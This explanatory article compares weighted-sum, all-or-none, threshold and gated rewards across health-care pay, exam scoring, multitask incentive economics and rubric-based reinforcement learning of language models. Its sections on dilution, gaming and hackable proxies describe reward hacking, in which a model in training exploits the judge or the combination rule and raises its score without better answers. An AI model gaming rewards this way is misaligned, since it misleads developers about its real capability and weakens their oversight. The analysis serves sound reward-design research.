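# Composite and all-or-none rewards for several criteria: incentives, gaming and AI reward design

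## How several criteria become one reward

Composite and all-or-none rewards are two ways of turning results on several criteria into one payment or training signal. A criterion is a single requirement that is judged separately, such as whether a patient received the recommended drug, a program passes test 4, or an answer gives the correct diagnosis. A composite score is a weighted sum or average of the results. An all-or-none reward is zero unless the work meets every criterion. Designers also use thresholds, which are levels of performance at which the reward starts, stops or jumps, and gates, which reward some criteria only if the work meets another, more important one. Health-care payers, examination boards and developers of AI models must choose among these rules, and the choice can change which of two pieces of work ranks higher.

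### Why the result is a single number

Anyone who pays for several things at once has to combine them into one amount of money, even if each has its own price. A clinic that earns $10 for each of five tasks receives the total, which is a weighted sum with equal weights. *Composite Measures of Health Care Provider Performance* (Shwartz, Restuccia and Rosen, 2015) adds two practical reasons for using a summary score in health care: it gives payers a basis for rewarding overall performance, and patients find it easier to understand than a long list of indicators. However, a manager who wants to know what to improve must go back to the individual measures.

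The same need arises in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Standard methods try to increase a single number, the reward. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) lists combining diverse objectives into a single signal as one of the primary challenges of training on several at once. This step is called scalarization, and *Focal Reward* (2026) describes it as compressing feedback on each criterion into a scalar.

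Some theorists object to reducing several criteria to a single reward. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues that a system trained on one number can only maximise a single objective or a fixed mixture of several, while a system that receives separate rewards could optimise any measure of utility built from them. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), which examines whether a single reward can express every goal, cites proofs that some problems with several objectives cannot be restated as problems with one. Even if these objections are right, the designer of a bonus scheme or a training run still has to decide whether success on one criterion makes up for failure on another.

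### The rules, applied to two answers

Suppose a patient describes symptoms to a language model, and five equally weighted criteria apply to its answer. The critical criterion is giving the correct diagnosis. The other four are easy: explaining the symptoms in plain words, naming a follow-up test, recommending rest and fluids, and saying when to come back. Answer A meets the four easy criteria but gets the diagnosis wrong. Answer B gives the correct diagnosis, explains the symptoms and names the test, but leaves out the last two items. Let s be 1 for a criterion met and 0 for one missed, with s₁ for the diagnosis, and let each weight w be 0.2.

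| Rule | Reward | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₅s₅ | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| All-or-none | s₁ × s₂ × … × s₅ | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold at 0.7 | 1 if the weighted sum is at least 0.7, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gate on the diagnosis | s₁ × weighted sum | 0 | 0.6 |
| Soft gate | weighted sum, halved if s₁ = 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Minimum of graded scores | lowest of the five scores | 0.2 | 0.4 |
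| Product of graded scores | all five scores multiplied together | 0.2 | 0.16 |

The weighted sum gives partial credit for meeting some of the criteria. It also allows compensation, so A's plain words and advice about fluids make up for its wrong diagnosis. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to train language models, dividing the sum by the total weight so that scores are comparable between prompts with long and short lists of criteria. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. If the diagnosis is essential and the other four criteria are optional, B scores higher, by 0.73 to 0.55. If the other four are important, A again scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.63. For this pair of answers, B scores higher only if the diagnosis weighs more than twice as much as each of the other criteria.

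Equal weights can also give different rewards for preventing the same number of events. Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a hospital that averages its rates of three kinds of adverse event, each weighted one third. There are 100 patients at risk of the first kind, 60 of the second and 40 of the third. Preventing ten events of the first kind lowers the average from 0.456 to 0.422. Preventing ten of the third kind instead lowers it to 0.372, because each event is a larger share of a smaller group.

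Under the all-or-none rule, missing one criterion earns the same score as missing five, so A and B both get zero. In health care, the measure is usually the share of patients who received every treatment their condition calls for, such as all six out of six. Health-care writers, including Shwartz and colleagues, often call this measure a composite too, which can mislead because meeting one criterion doesn't make up for missing another.

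A threshold on the total falls between the two. Health-care versions count a patient as a success after four or five of the six treatments, or after 70% of those for which the patient was eligible. All-or-none is the same rule with the threshold at 100%. With a lower threshold, strong results on some criteria can still make up for weak results on others, provided the total reaches the threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, answer A gets the full reward and B gets nothing, while at 0.6 both get the full reward. The threshold is the same regardless of which criterion an answer missed.

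A gate puts B ahead of A. It gives A no reward for its four easy successes because the diagnosis is wrong, and it leaves B's partial credit unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a gate that multiplies the weighted sum by 0 or 1. The multiplier is 0 if any essential criterion scores below half marks, or if two or more essential criteria earn only partial marks. A second multiplier does the same for faults of form, such as text that repeats itself in a loop. A soft gate reduces the reward instead of removing it. In this example, multiplying A's reward by any factor below 0.75, such as one half, puts it behind B.

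The minimum and the product, in the last two rows of the table, need graded scores, because with only passes and fails both reduce to all-or-none. Suppose the judge gives A's diagnosis 0.2 for naming a related illness, gives B 0.4 on each of its two weak points, and awards full marks everywhere else. B ranks higher under the minimum, by 0.4 to 0.2, but A ranks higher under the product, by 0.2 to 0.16, because B's two low scores are multiplied together.

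Designers also mix the rules. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes sorting criteria into a few groups, giving credit for a group only if all its criteria are met, and then adding up the credit. If the diagnosis and the follow-up test form one group, worth 0.4, and the remaining three criteria form another, worth 0.6, then A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.4. Meeting one criterion no longer makes up for missing another in the same group. But credit for one group can still make up for losing another, as the paper acknowledges, so the result depends on how the designer groups the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues also test implicit aggregation, in which the judging model sees the whole list and returns one overall mark without a written formula, so nobody can see what rule it uses to combine the criteria.

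### Compensatory and conjunctive scoring

Examiners faced the same choice long before AI developers did. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, call scoring compensatory when a high score in one area can make up for a low score in another, and conjunctive when the candidate must pass each area separately. In their example, the pass marks are 26 in geometry and 30 in algebra. A student who scores 20 in geometry and 36 in algebra fails under conjunctive scoring but passes under compensatory scoring, because the total of 56 equals the combined pass mark. A weighted sum is compensatory, though an exam also applies a pass mark to the total, and an all-or-none reward is conjunctive.

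Zieky and Perie think compensation is sensible in many academic subjects, where people have different strengths. They reject it for tests of English as a second language, because reading well should not make up for being unable to speak. They also note a drawback of the conjunctive rule: the least reliable part controls the outcome. Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, measured this effect at Heidelberg's medical faculty, where 147 students had to pass two written papers and a practical examination separately. Each part had a reliability above 0.75, but the combined decision matched the students' estimated true standing with a kappa of only 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Only seven students failed, and a low failure rate itself depresses kappa, so the figure would not apply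 to a harder examination. All-or-none rewards are similarly sensitive to an error on a single criterion. If a judge wrongly fails one criterion out of five and passes the rest, an equally weighted sum drops by 0.2, while an all-or-none reward drops from 1 to 0.

### How a reward trains a language model

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to each possible output. In each round of training, the policy produces several answers to the same prompt, each sampled at random according to its current probabilities. A judge then checks each answer against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, often with weights. The judge may be another language model or a program, such as a set of tests for computer code. A combination rule turns the verdicts on each answer into one reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the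 policy to make answers with higher rewards more probable.

In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, a strong language model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for every prompt, the policy (a model with seven billion parameters) produced 16 answers to each prompt, and a second model judged them. The researchers treat mathematics and coding tasks with a single automatic check as the special case of a rubric with one criterion. Developers often add another reward even for such tasks. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained their model on the equally weighted sum of a reward for accuracy and a reward for correct format. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, find various combination rules in use, including learned weights and products over reasoning steps,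 but *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes summing or averaging as the default.

Many of these projects use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO scores each answer against the other answers to the same prompt. The score, called the advantage, is

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

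A positive advantage makes an answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an answer's value matters only relative to that of the other answers.

For example, a group of four might contain answers A and B from above, an answer C that meets two of the easy criteria, and an answer D that meets one. C and D both get the diagnosis wrong.

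| Answer | Weighted sum: reward | Advantage | Gate: reward | Advantage | All-or-none: reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | +1.34 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | +0.45 | 0.6 | +1.73 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.45 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.2 | −1.34 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted sum pushes the policy hardest towards A, the answer with the wrong diagnosis. The gate pushes it towards B and away from the rest. The all-or-none reward doesn't push it at all, because every answer's reward equals the group's mean. The same would happen if all four answers scored 1, or all four scored 0.8.

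*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that when rewards are either 0 or 1, the strength of the update is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of four, that is 0.5 when two answers pass, 0.43 when one or three pass, and 0 when the group is unanimous, with all passing or all failing. From recorded success rates on about 215,000 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. A rule that few answers can satisfy will produce more such groups. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, samples extra prompts and discards those whose answers were all right or all wrong.

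### Dilution, gaming and reward hacking

Splitting a fixed total reward among more criteria weakens the incentive to meet each one, which is called dilution. If the total is 1 and the weights are equal, each of five criteria is worth 0.2. *Rubrics as Rewards* uses rubrics of 7 to 20 items, so with equal weights each item would be worth about 0.14 in the shortest rubrics and 0.05 in the longest.

Gaming means raising a measured result without producing the improvement it was meant to indicate. Shwartz and colleagues mention a hospital measure that can be gamed, the rate of blood clots after surgery. Hospitals find more clots when they look harder, so a hospital could improve its recorded rate by looking less. When an AI model in training similarly raises its reward without doing more of what its designers wanted, this is called reward hacking. The model need not intend this, since the training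 algorithm reinforces whatever scores well.

A policy can hack its reward by exploiting either the judge or the combination rule, and the remedies differ. It exploits the judge when its answer passes a criterion it does not meet. Guo and colleagues did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models in large training runs. For general tasks, where they had no reliable program to check answers, they used rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps.

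Every verdict on answer A is correct, including the fail on the diagnosis, but the weighted sum still gives it 0.8 and ranks it above B. A policy may drift towards such answers when easy criteria add as much reward as hard ones. It is then exploiting the combination rule, and a more accurate judge would not stop it. A policy can exploit both the combination rule and the judge's errors in the same run. After training on a weighted sum, the medical model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also received conflicting verdicts on nearly half of the criteria written by physicians, with a pass from a judge related to the training judge and a fail from an unrelated one. Before training, the share was about a quarter.

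*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* considers an intermediate case, in which judges return graded scores and correctly separate met criteria from missed ones, but with a wider gap on some criteria than on others. If meeting one criterion raises its score from 0.1 to 0.9 and meeting another raises its score only from 0.4 to 0.6, the first counts four times as much in the sum, even though the designer gave both the same weight.

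## What theory predicts for weighted sums

Under a weighted sum, each weight sets how much a worker earns for one more unit of a result. Economists have long studied how workers divide their effort when only some results earn pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out a model that much later work builds on, including work on AI.

### The multitask model

An employer hires a worker, whom economists call the agent, to do several tasks. The agent chooses how much effort to put into each task, at a personal cost that rises more and more steeply. The employer benefits from the effort but cannot observe it. She sees only noisy measures of some tasks, and pays a fixed wage plus a rate α for each unit measured. The agent dislikes risk, so noise in the measures makes incentive pay more expensive. On every task that gets any effort, the agent works until one more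 unit costs as much as it earns:

αᵢ = marginal cost of effort on task i.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a task that nobody measures has a rate of zero but can still get some effort, because people are assumed to enjoy work up to a point and need incentives only beyond it.

One of their examples is a teacher whose pupils sit tests of basic skills but not of higher-order thinking. To put numbers on it, let t₁ be her weekly hours on basic skills and t₂ her hours on thinking skills, and let her cost be

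C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 6t₁ − 6t₂.

The last two terms stand for her enjoyment of the work. The term ½t₁t₂ makes the tasks substitutes, so an hour on one raises the marginal cost of an hour on the other. Setting the marginal cost of the first task to α and that of the second to zero gives t₁ = 4 + 4α/3 and t₂ = 4 − 2α/3.

| Rate paid for basic skills | Hours on basic skills | Hours on thinking skills | Value if an hour on thinking is worth 3 and an hour on basics 1 |
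|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 14 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The bonus gets the teacher to put in 12 hours instead of 8. But she spends four fewer hours on thinking skills, and at these values the school is worse off.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive the bonus rate that is best for employer and agent together. If noise is negligible, this rate equals the value of the measured task minus a correction for the unmeasured one. In this example, the correction is half the value of an hour on thinking skills. If an hour on either task is worth 1, the best rate is 0.5, half of what it would be if the tasks did not compete. If an hour on thinking skills is worth 3 and an hour on the measured task is still worth 1, the best rate is −0.5, so any bonus does harm. When the tasks are complements, meaning that work on one makes the other easier, the correction changes sign and the unmeasured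 task becomes a reason to pay more for the measured one.

In the extreme case, the agent's cost depends only on the total hours worked, however they are split between tasks. Any bonus for the measured task then draws all the effort to it. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why contracts for home remodelling rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. If a job is worthless without care and attention to detail, which nobody can measure, the best contract pays a fixed wage, even if the contractor does not mind risk. This result holds only if the contractor is willing to do some work without a bonus.

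The model allows only linear pay, which rules out contracts that pay for joint success. In earlier work, Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that linear pay is best when the agent adjusts effort continuously and watches the results accumulate. They consider the model best suited to piece rates and commissions over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year.

### Dilution

The rule that pay equals marginal cost also shows what happens when a designer adds criteria without adding money. Suppose an agent can earn R for raising the results on all k criteria by one unit, and the weights are equal, so each criterion pays R/k per unit. Let each unit of effort produce one unit of result, and let effort e on a criterion cost ½e². The agent then chooses e = R/k. The net gain from each criterion is the pay, (R/k)², minus the cost, ½(R/k)², which leaves ½(R/k)². With R = 12:

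| Criteria | Pay per unit | Effort on each | Total effort | Net gain from each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 0.5 |

Effort on each criterion falls in proportion to 1/k, but the agent's net gain from that effort falls in proportion to 1/k². The faster fall in net gain matters if a criterion also has a fixed cost, such as learning a new procedure, that the agent incurs only if they work on that criterion. With a fixed cost of 2 per criterion, the agent works on every criterion when there are five, is indifferent when there are six and works on none when there are 12. If fixed costs differ, the agent drops the criteria with the highest fixed costs first. With four criteria, they drop any with a fixed cost above 4.5.

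Holmstrom and Milgrom point to another kind of fixed cost. If even the first unit of effort on a task is unpleasant, people will put no effort into it when the reward rate is too low to make up for that. A designer who keeps splitting the same total reward among more criteria will eventually push the rate that low.

Total effort stays at 12 in the table because effort on one criterion does not make the others harder. If all the effort comes out of the same working day and its cost is ½ × (total effort)², then total effort equals the pay per unit. With four criteria, the agent then supplies 3 units altogether instead of 12, so dilution is worse when the criteria compete for the same time. Dilution disappears if one action advances every criterion at once, because an action that raises all k results by one unit earns k × R/k = R, regardless of k.

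### Equal pay for easy and hard criteria

In a weighted sum, the reward for meeting a criterion doesn't depend on how hard it is to meet. If pᵢ is the probability that a policy meets criterion i and wᵢ is that criterion's weight, the expected reward is w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ, so raising any pᵢ by 0.1 adds 0.1wᵢ. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care with a reminder to stay hydrated. With equal weights, both add the same reward, but the decision needs clinical reasoning that the model doesn't reliably have, while the reminder needs almost no learning beyond its earlier training. Maximising expected reward therefore doesn't favour the decision over the reminder. The paper presents this as an argument about the objective, not a proof of where training will end, and tests it by editing answers and recording how the reward changes.

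If effort e on criterion i reduces the agent's payoff by ½cᵢe², the agent chooses e = wᵢ/cᵢ, where wᵢ is the criterion's weight. At equal weights, a criterion with four times the cᵢ gets a quarter of the effort. In principle the designer can correct this by giving it four times the weight, but that requires knowing each cᵢ. Changing the weights did not fix the problem in the paper's own experiments.

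This argument holds only until the policy has met the easy criteria. Once a policy includes the reminder in every answer, the reminder cannot raise the reward any further, and the policy can gain only by meeting harder criteria. It will therefore keep neglecting those only if the supply of easy criteria is long, training stops early, or the easy additions interfere with the hard criterion.

### Compromises that no weights select

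Weighted sums have another weakness, unrelated to cost. Suppose only three answers to a question are possible, and a judge scores each from 0 to 10 for thoroughness and for clarity. The middle columns show the weighted sum at different weights on thoroughness, with the remaining weight on clarity.

| Answer | Thoroughness | Clarity | Weight 0.3 | Weight 0.49 | Weight 0.51 | Weight 0.7 | Minimum |
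|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 1 | 3.4 | 4.92 | 5.08 | 6.6 | 1 |
| Y | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.0 | 4 |
| Z | 1 | 9 | 6.6 | 5.08 | 4.92 | 3.4 | 1 |

Y is a compromise that is clearer than X and more thorough than Z. Neither beats it on both criteria, so it is Pareto-optimal. But Y never has the highest weighted sum, because at any weights either X or Z scores at least 5. Y does win if each answer is judged by its lower score. The table also shows that a small change in weights can have a large effect. Raising the weight on thoroughness from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the best answer from Z to X, which raises the thoroughness score from 1 to 9.

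On a graph of the two scores, Y lies below the straight line from X to Z. Maximising a weighted sum means sliding a straight line outwards until it touches the last available point. At any slope, the sliding line passes Y before it reaches the last point, which is always X or Z. If Y scored 5.5 on both criteria, it would lie above the line from X to Z and win at any weight between about 0.44 and 0.56.

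*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) found the same weakness in reinforcement learning experiments, where a weighted sum had trouble finding solutions in such dips. The Chebyshev (or Tchebycheff) rule, which uses the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, found several of them but not all. Curved rules can also be harder to train with. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that one repair to such a rule made the training signal too noisy for the algorithm to control.

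How much this matters depends on the task. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which improves the software around AI agents, points out that the guarantee of finding every compromise is useful only when the objectives conflict. In the last round of search on one of its benchmarks, a single candidate was best on both objectives. It also depends on whether the designer cares about averages or about each answer. A policy that gives X half the time and Z the other half averages 5 on both criteria, which is better than Y, but every reader gets an answer that is either very unclear or very thin.

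### Rewards that leave something out

A list of criteria seldom covers everything its designer wants. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens when an AI system pursues a reward that includes only some of the attributes people value. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes. In their example, the designers of a content recommender value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The reward counts only revenue and engagement quality.

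Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, a total utility of 16. As it shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the two attributes the reward counts, utility rises to a maximum of 20, when all four attributes are at 5. The reward is then 10 and can still rise, so the system continues. If no attribute can fall below zero, it stops with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 and the other two at zero. The reward has risen to 14.1, but utility has fallen to 14.1, below its starting value.

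Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, every attribute omitted from the reward ends at its lowest possible value. They also show that the damage has no limit under two conditions. Loosely, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing benefits from each attribute, or rising costs of producing it, tend to create the first condition. Under these conditions, the damage is unlimited for any continuous reward that always rises with the attributes it lists, so choosing better weights for those attributes does not prevent it.

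Their remedies change the process instead. One is to hold the omitted attributes constant, which is hard when nobody has listed them. Another is to revise the reward as the system proceeds so that it always includes the attributes that currently matter most. This guarantees improvement only if the system makes small enough changes between revisions and does not waste resources.

A reward that includes every criterion can still have the wrong weights. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a substitute reward, or proxy, hackable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from the true reward. In the paper's example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is not hackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning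 the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards all three rooms equally is not hackable if the true values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

These safe cases depend on the robot having only eight possible policies, one for each set of rooms. If it can also clean a room with some probability, the first proxy is no longer safe. Cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5 under both rewards. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic 40% of the time earns 0.4 under the proxy but 1.4 under the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the available policies include every small adjustment of the probabilities around some policy, two rewards can avoid all disagreement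 only if they rank every pair of policies identically or one of them is constant.

When a proxy weights the criteria differently from the true objective, a policy can raise the proxy while lowering the true score. Suppose the true weights on two criteria are 0.5 each, and the proxy's weights are 0.6 and 0.4. A policy that gains 10 points on the first criterion and loses 11 on the second raises the proxy by 1.6 and lowers the true score by 0.5. With the same 10-point gain, the proxy rises and the true score falls for any loss between 10 and 15 points on the second criterion.

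For a finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that useful safe proxies always exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, that the policies' behaviour must not all lie along a single line. A language model assigns probabilities to its outputs, so it is closer to the case where such proxies are impossible. But no network can reach every conceivable policy, so the impossibility theorem does not strictly settle the question for language models. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability arguably too strict. One pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training would never come near either of them, and the definition ignores how large the loss is.

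### When linear scoring is enough

The best argument for weighted sums comes from Kleinberg and Raghavan's *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018). A student has a fixed amount of time to study, cheat on the test or copy homework answers, and the teacher sees only the test and homework scores. In one of their cases, an hour of cheating adds 3 units to the test score, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework score, and an hour of studying adds 2 to each. If only one score counted, cheating or copying would raise it more than studying. A weighted sum can make studying the best choice because it counts the gains on both scores. If the final mark rises in direct proportion to these units and the two scores count equally, an hour of studying is worth 2 and an hour of cheating or copying 1.5. Studying remains the best choice as long as the test's weight is between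 one third and two thirds.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any monotone rule can induce a given division of effort, some weighted sum can too. A rule is monotone if better scores never reduce the result and, at every point, there is some score whose improvement would raise it. The proof depends on whether the agent can replace the desired action with others that produce the same scores with less effort. Suppose cheating and copying yielded 5 units an hour instead of 3. The student could replace an hour of studying with 0.4 hours of each, get the same two scores and use the remaining 0.2 hours to raise them further. Every monotone rule would reward this swap, so none could induce the student to study. When no such swap exists, Kleinberg and Raghavan show how to compute weights that work. If no weights work, then no other monotone formula will either, so the designer needs different measurements.

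The theorem does not compare weighted sums with all-or-none rewards, which are not monotone in this sense because improving one of two failed criteria earns nothing. It also assumes that the evaluator knows how each action affects each score and that all agents are alike.

The last assumption matters a great deal, because when one rule must serve agents with different opportunities to cheat, a non-linear rule can succeed where every weighted sum fails. *Multiagent Evaluation Mechanisms* (Alon, Dobson and colleagues, 2020) considers two types of student graded by the same rule on homework and a test. For both types, an hour of studying adds 4 points to each score. An hour of cheating adds 9 points to the homework score for the first type and to the test score for the second. The first type will study only if the test's weight is at least 1.25 times the homework's, and the second only if the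 homework's weight is at least 1.25 times the test's. No weights satisfy both conditions, but grading on the lower of the two scores makes both types study, because cheating never raises a student's lower score. A reward that scores answers to many kinds of prompt may face a similar problem, since the easiest shortcut can differ from prompt to prompt.

### Hiding the weights

If agents concentrate on whatever pays best, a designer might keep the weights secret. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) analyse this in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, using a model with two tasks where only the agent knows which one takes less effort. The agent favours that task when the weights are known, but an opaque scheme leaves the agent unsure which task will earn more.

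Suppose an agent has 10 hours to divide between two tasks. If both pay 2 an hour, any division earns 20, so the agent will spend all 10 hours on whichever task takes slightly less effort. Now suppose a coin toss after the work is done decides which task pays 3 an hour and which pays 1. Ten hours on one task earn either 30 or 10, while five hours on each earn 20 for certain. An agent who dislikes risk will accept some extra effort to balance the two. Such opaque schemes expose the agent to more risk, for which an employer normally has to pay. Ederer and colleagues still find environments in which opacity beats every transparent scheme they consider and eliminates the loss caused by the agent's private knowledge.

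Kleinberg and Raghavan are more doubtful about secrecy in practice. People learn about a rule by watching the decisions it produces, and insiders who know how it works gain an advantage.

### From paid agents to trained models

A language model does not tire or need a wage, but the results on missed compromises and hackable proxies still apply to it because they depend only on how a reward ranks the available outcomes. The multitask model and the equal-rate argument apply only if something else takes the place of effort cost.

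Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, assume that a model divides a limited computation budget among the dimensions of quality. They claim only that the model behaves as if it were maximising something, not that it literally does. Its effective weight on a dimension is λr + (1 − λ)w, where w is the designer's true weight, r is the weight in the reward (zero for an unmeasured dimension) and λ is the degree to which the reward drives behaviour. If λ is 0.5 and the true weights are all 1, a dimension that the reward overweights at 2 has an effective weight of 1.5, and an unmeasured dimension has 0.5. Wang and Huang prove that the model gives unmeasured dimensions no more than their ideal share of the budget, and normally less. The budget is the weak point of the analogy, because a model that can write a longer answer can add one item without giving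 up another until it reaches a length limit.

A penalty on changing the policy can also stand in for effort cost. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) models the language model as an agent whose response to the reward is limited by a term of this kind, called entropy regularisation. The common version penalises distance from the starting policy with strength β. If the criteria are independent, the ideal response multiplies the odds of meeting a criterion with weight w by e^(w/β). With a weight of 0.2 and β of 0.1, the odds rise about 7.4 times. A habit that the model shows in 50% of its answers rises to 88%, while a skill it shows in 1% rises to only 7%, so equal weights favour what the model already does often. If the designer doubles the number of criteria and so halves each weight, both effects weaken, and the figures become 73% and 2.7%.

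Many training runs have no such penalty, and GRPO also changes how much adding criteria weakens the incentive to meet each one. It divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group, so the scale of the total doesn't matter. Suppose there are k independent criteria with equal weights, and the policy meets each of them half the time. The standard deviation of the total is then 1/(2√k). Meeting one more criterion adds 1/k to the reward, which raises the advantage by 2/√k. Quadrupling the number of criteria therefore halves the incentive to meet each one, whereas the model of a paid agent predicts that it would fall to a quarter.

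The closest counterpart to a fixed cost is a criterion that the policy almost never meets by chance. If none of the sampled answers meets it, it creates no difference in reward between them, so training can't favour it however large its weight. A fixed wage corresponds to a constant reward, which leaves the policy's behaviour unchanged.

Standard training maximises the average reward, so a worker's risk aversion has no obvious counterpart in the policy. If a designer draws the weights at random and the policy cannot see them, its average reward is the same as if each weight were fixed at its average. This is only approximately true under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, but that division gives the policy no general reason to hedge as a cautious worker would.

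## What theory predicts for all-or-none rewards and thresholds

An all-or-none reward makes the payoff from meeting each criterion depend on meeting all the others. In some economic models, an employer gains a great deal from tying tasks together like this, while in others it makes effort collapse or encourages manipulation. The models differ mainly in what the employer knows and what the agent can do.

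### Agents who would rather specialise

MacDonald and Marx (2001), in *Adverse Specialization*, study an agent who prefers to concentrate on one activity while the employer wants a balance. The activities are substitutes for the agent but complements for the employer, for whom success on one is worth more if the others succeed too. Manufacturing has many such cases, such as a car with defective brakes, which is useless at best (an example from *The O ring theory*). They show that the best pay scheme makes the agent treat the activities as complements too, by giving large rewards only for success on several of them.

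Suppose an engineer can split the week between building a product and testing it, spend it all on building, or do nothing. The employer wants the engineer to split the week but sees only which tasks succeed.

| Engineer's choice | Cost of effort | Both succeed | Exactly one succeeds | Neither succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the week | 2 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Only build | 1 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
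| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the employer pays for each success separately, she must offer at least 5 per success to make splitting the week as attractive as only building. That costs her 6 on average. A bonus of 5.56 for joint success gets the same behaviour for 2 on average, which just covers the engineer's effort. Splitting the week adds only 0.2 to the expected number of successes but makes joint success four times as likely, so a given sum has more effect when the employer pays it for joint success.

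MacDonald and Marx also find that the best scheme is typically nonmonotone, meaning that a better set of results can earn less. In the table, a single success is the typical result of only building, whereas two failures are more common when the engineer splits the week. An employer worried only about specialisation would therefore pay less for one success than for two failures. In this example she cannot pay much less, because paying for two failures would reward doing nothing.

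### Pooling projects under one manager

A second argument for joint rewards concerns the cost of bonuses. *Limited-Liability and Incentive Contracting with Multiple Projects* (Laux, 2001) considers a manager who is indifferent to risk and has limited liability, so pay cannot fall below some minimum. The employer cannot fine the manager for failure and has to rely on bonuses, which usually exceed the amount needed to compensate for the effort. Laux shows that putting several projects under one manager relaxes the limited-liability constraint.

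Suppose each project succeeds with probability 0.8 if the manager works on it and 0.4 otherwise, the work costs the manager 1 per project, and the minimum pay is zero. With one project, the bonus must be 2.5, because working raises the chance of earning it by 0.4 and costs 1. The manager then earns 2 on average for effort that costs 1. With more projects, the employer pays a single bonus only if all of them succeed.

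| Projects | Chance that all succeed | Smallest bonus that works | Average pay, one manager | Average pay, separate managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 2.5 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 4.2 | 2.67 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 6.7 | 3.43 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 93.2 | 10.01 | 20 |

A manager who runs one project and does nothing still collects a bonus 40% of the time, but a manager who neglects two projects collects the joint bonus only 16% of the time. Failure on one project also forfeits the reward for the other, which acts as a fine the employer could not otherwise impose. Balmaceda (2011), in *Job Design and Incentives*, likewise finds that splitting a job into single-task jobs raises total pay when liability is limited, even if the tasks neither help nor hinder each other.

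Laux warns that the saving can lead employers to overload managers. In the table, a third project raises average pay by only 0.76, although the work on it costs the manager 1. The employer would therefore gain by adding a project that brings her 0.9, which is less than the cost of the effort. The results also depend heavily on the manager being indifferent to risk, since in the last row the manager of ten projects receives 93.2 about one time in nine and otherwise nothing.

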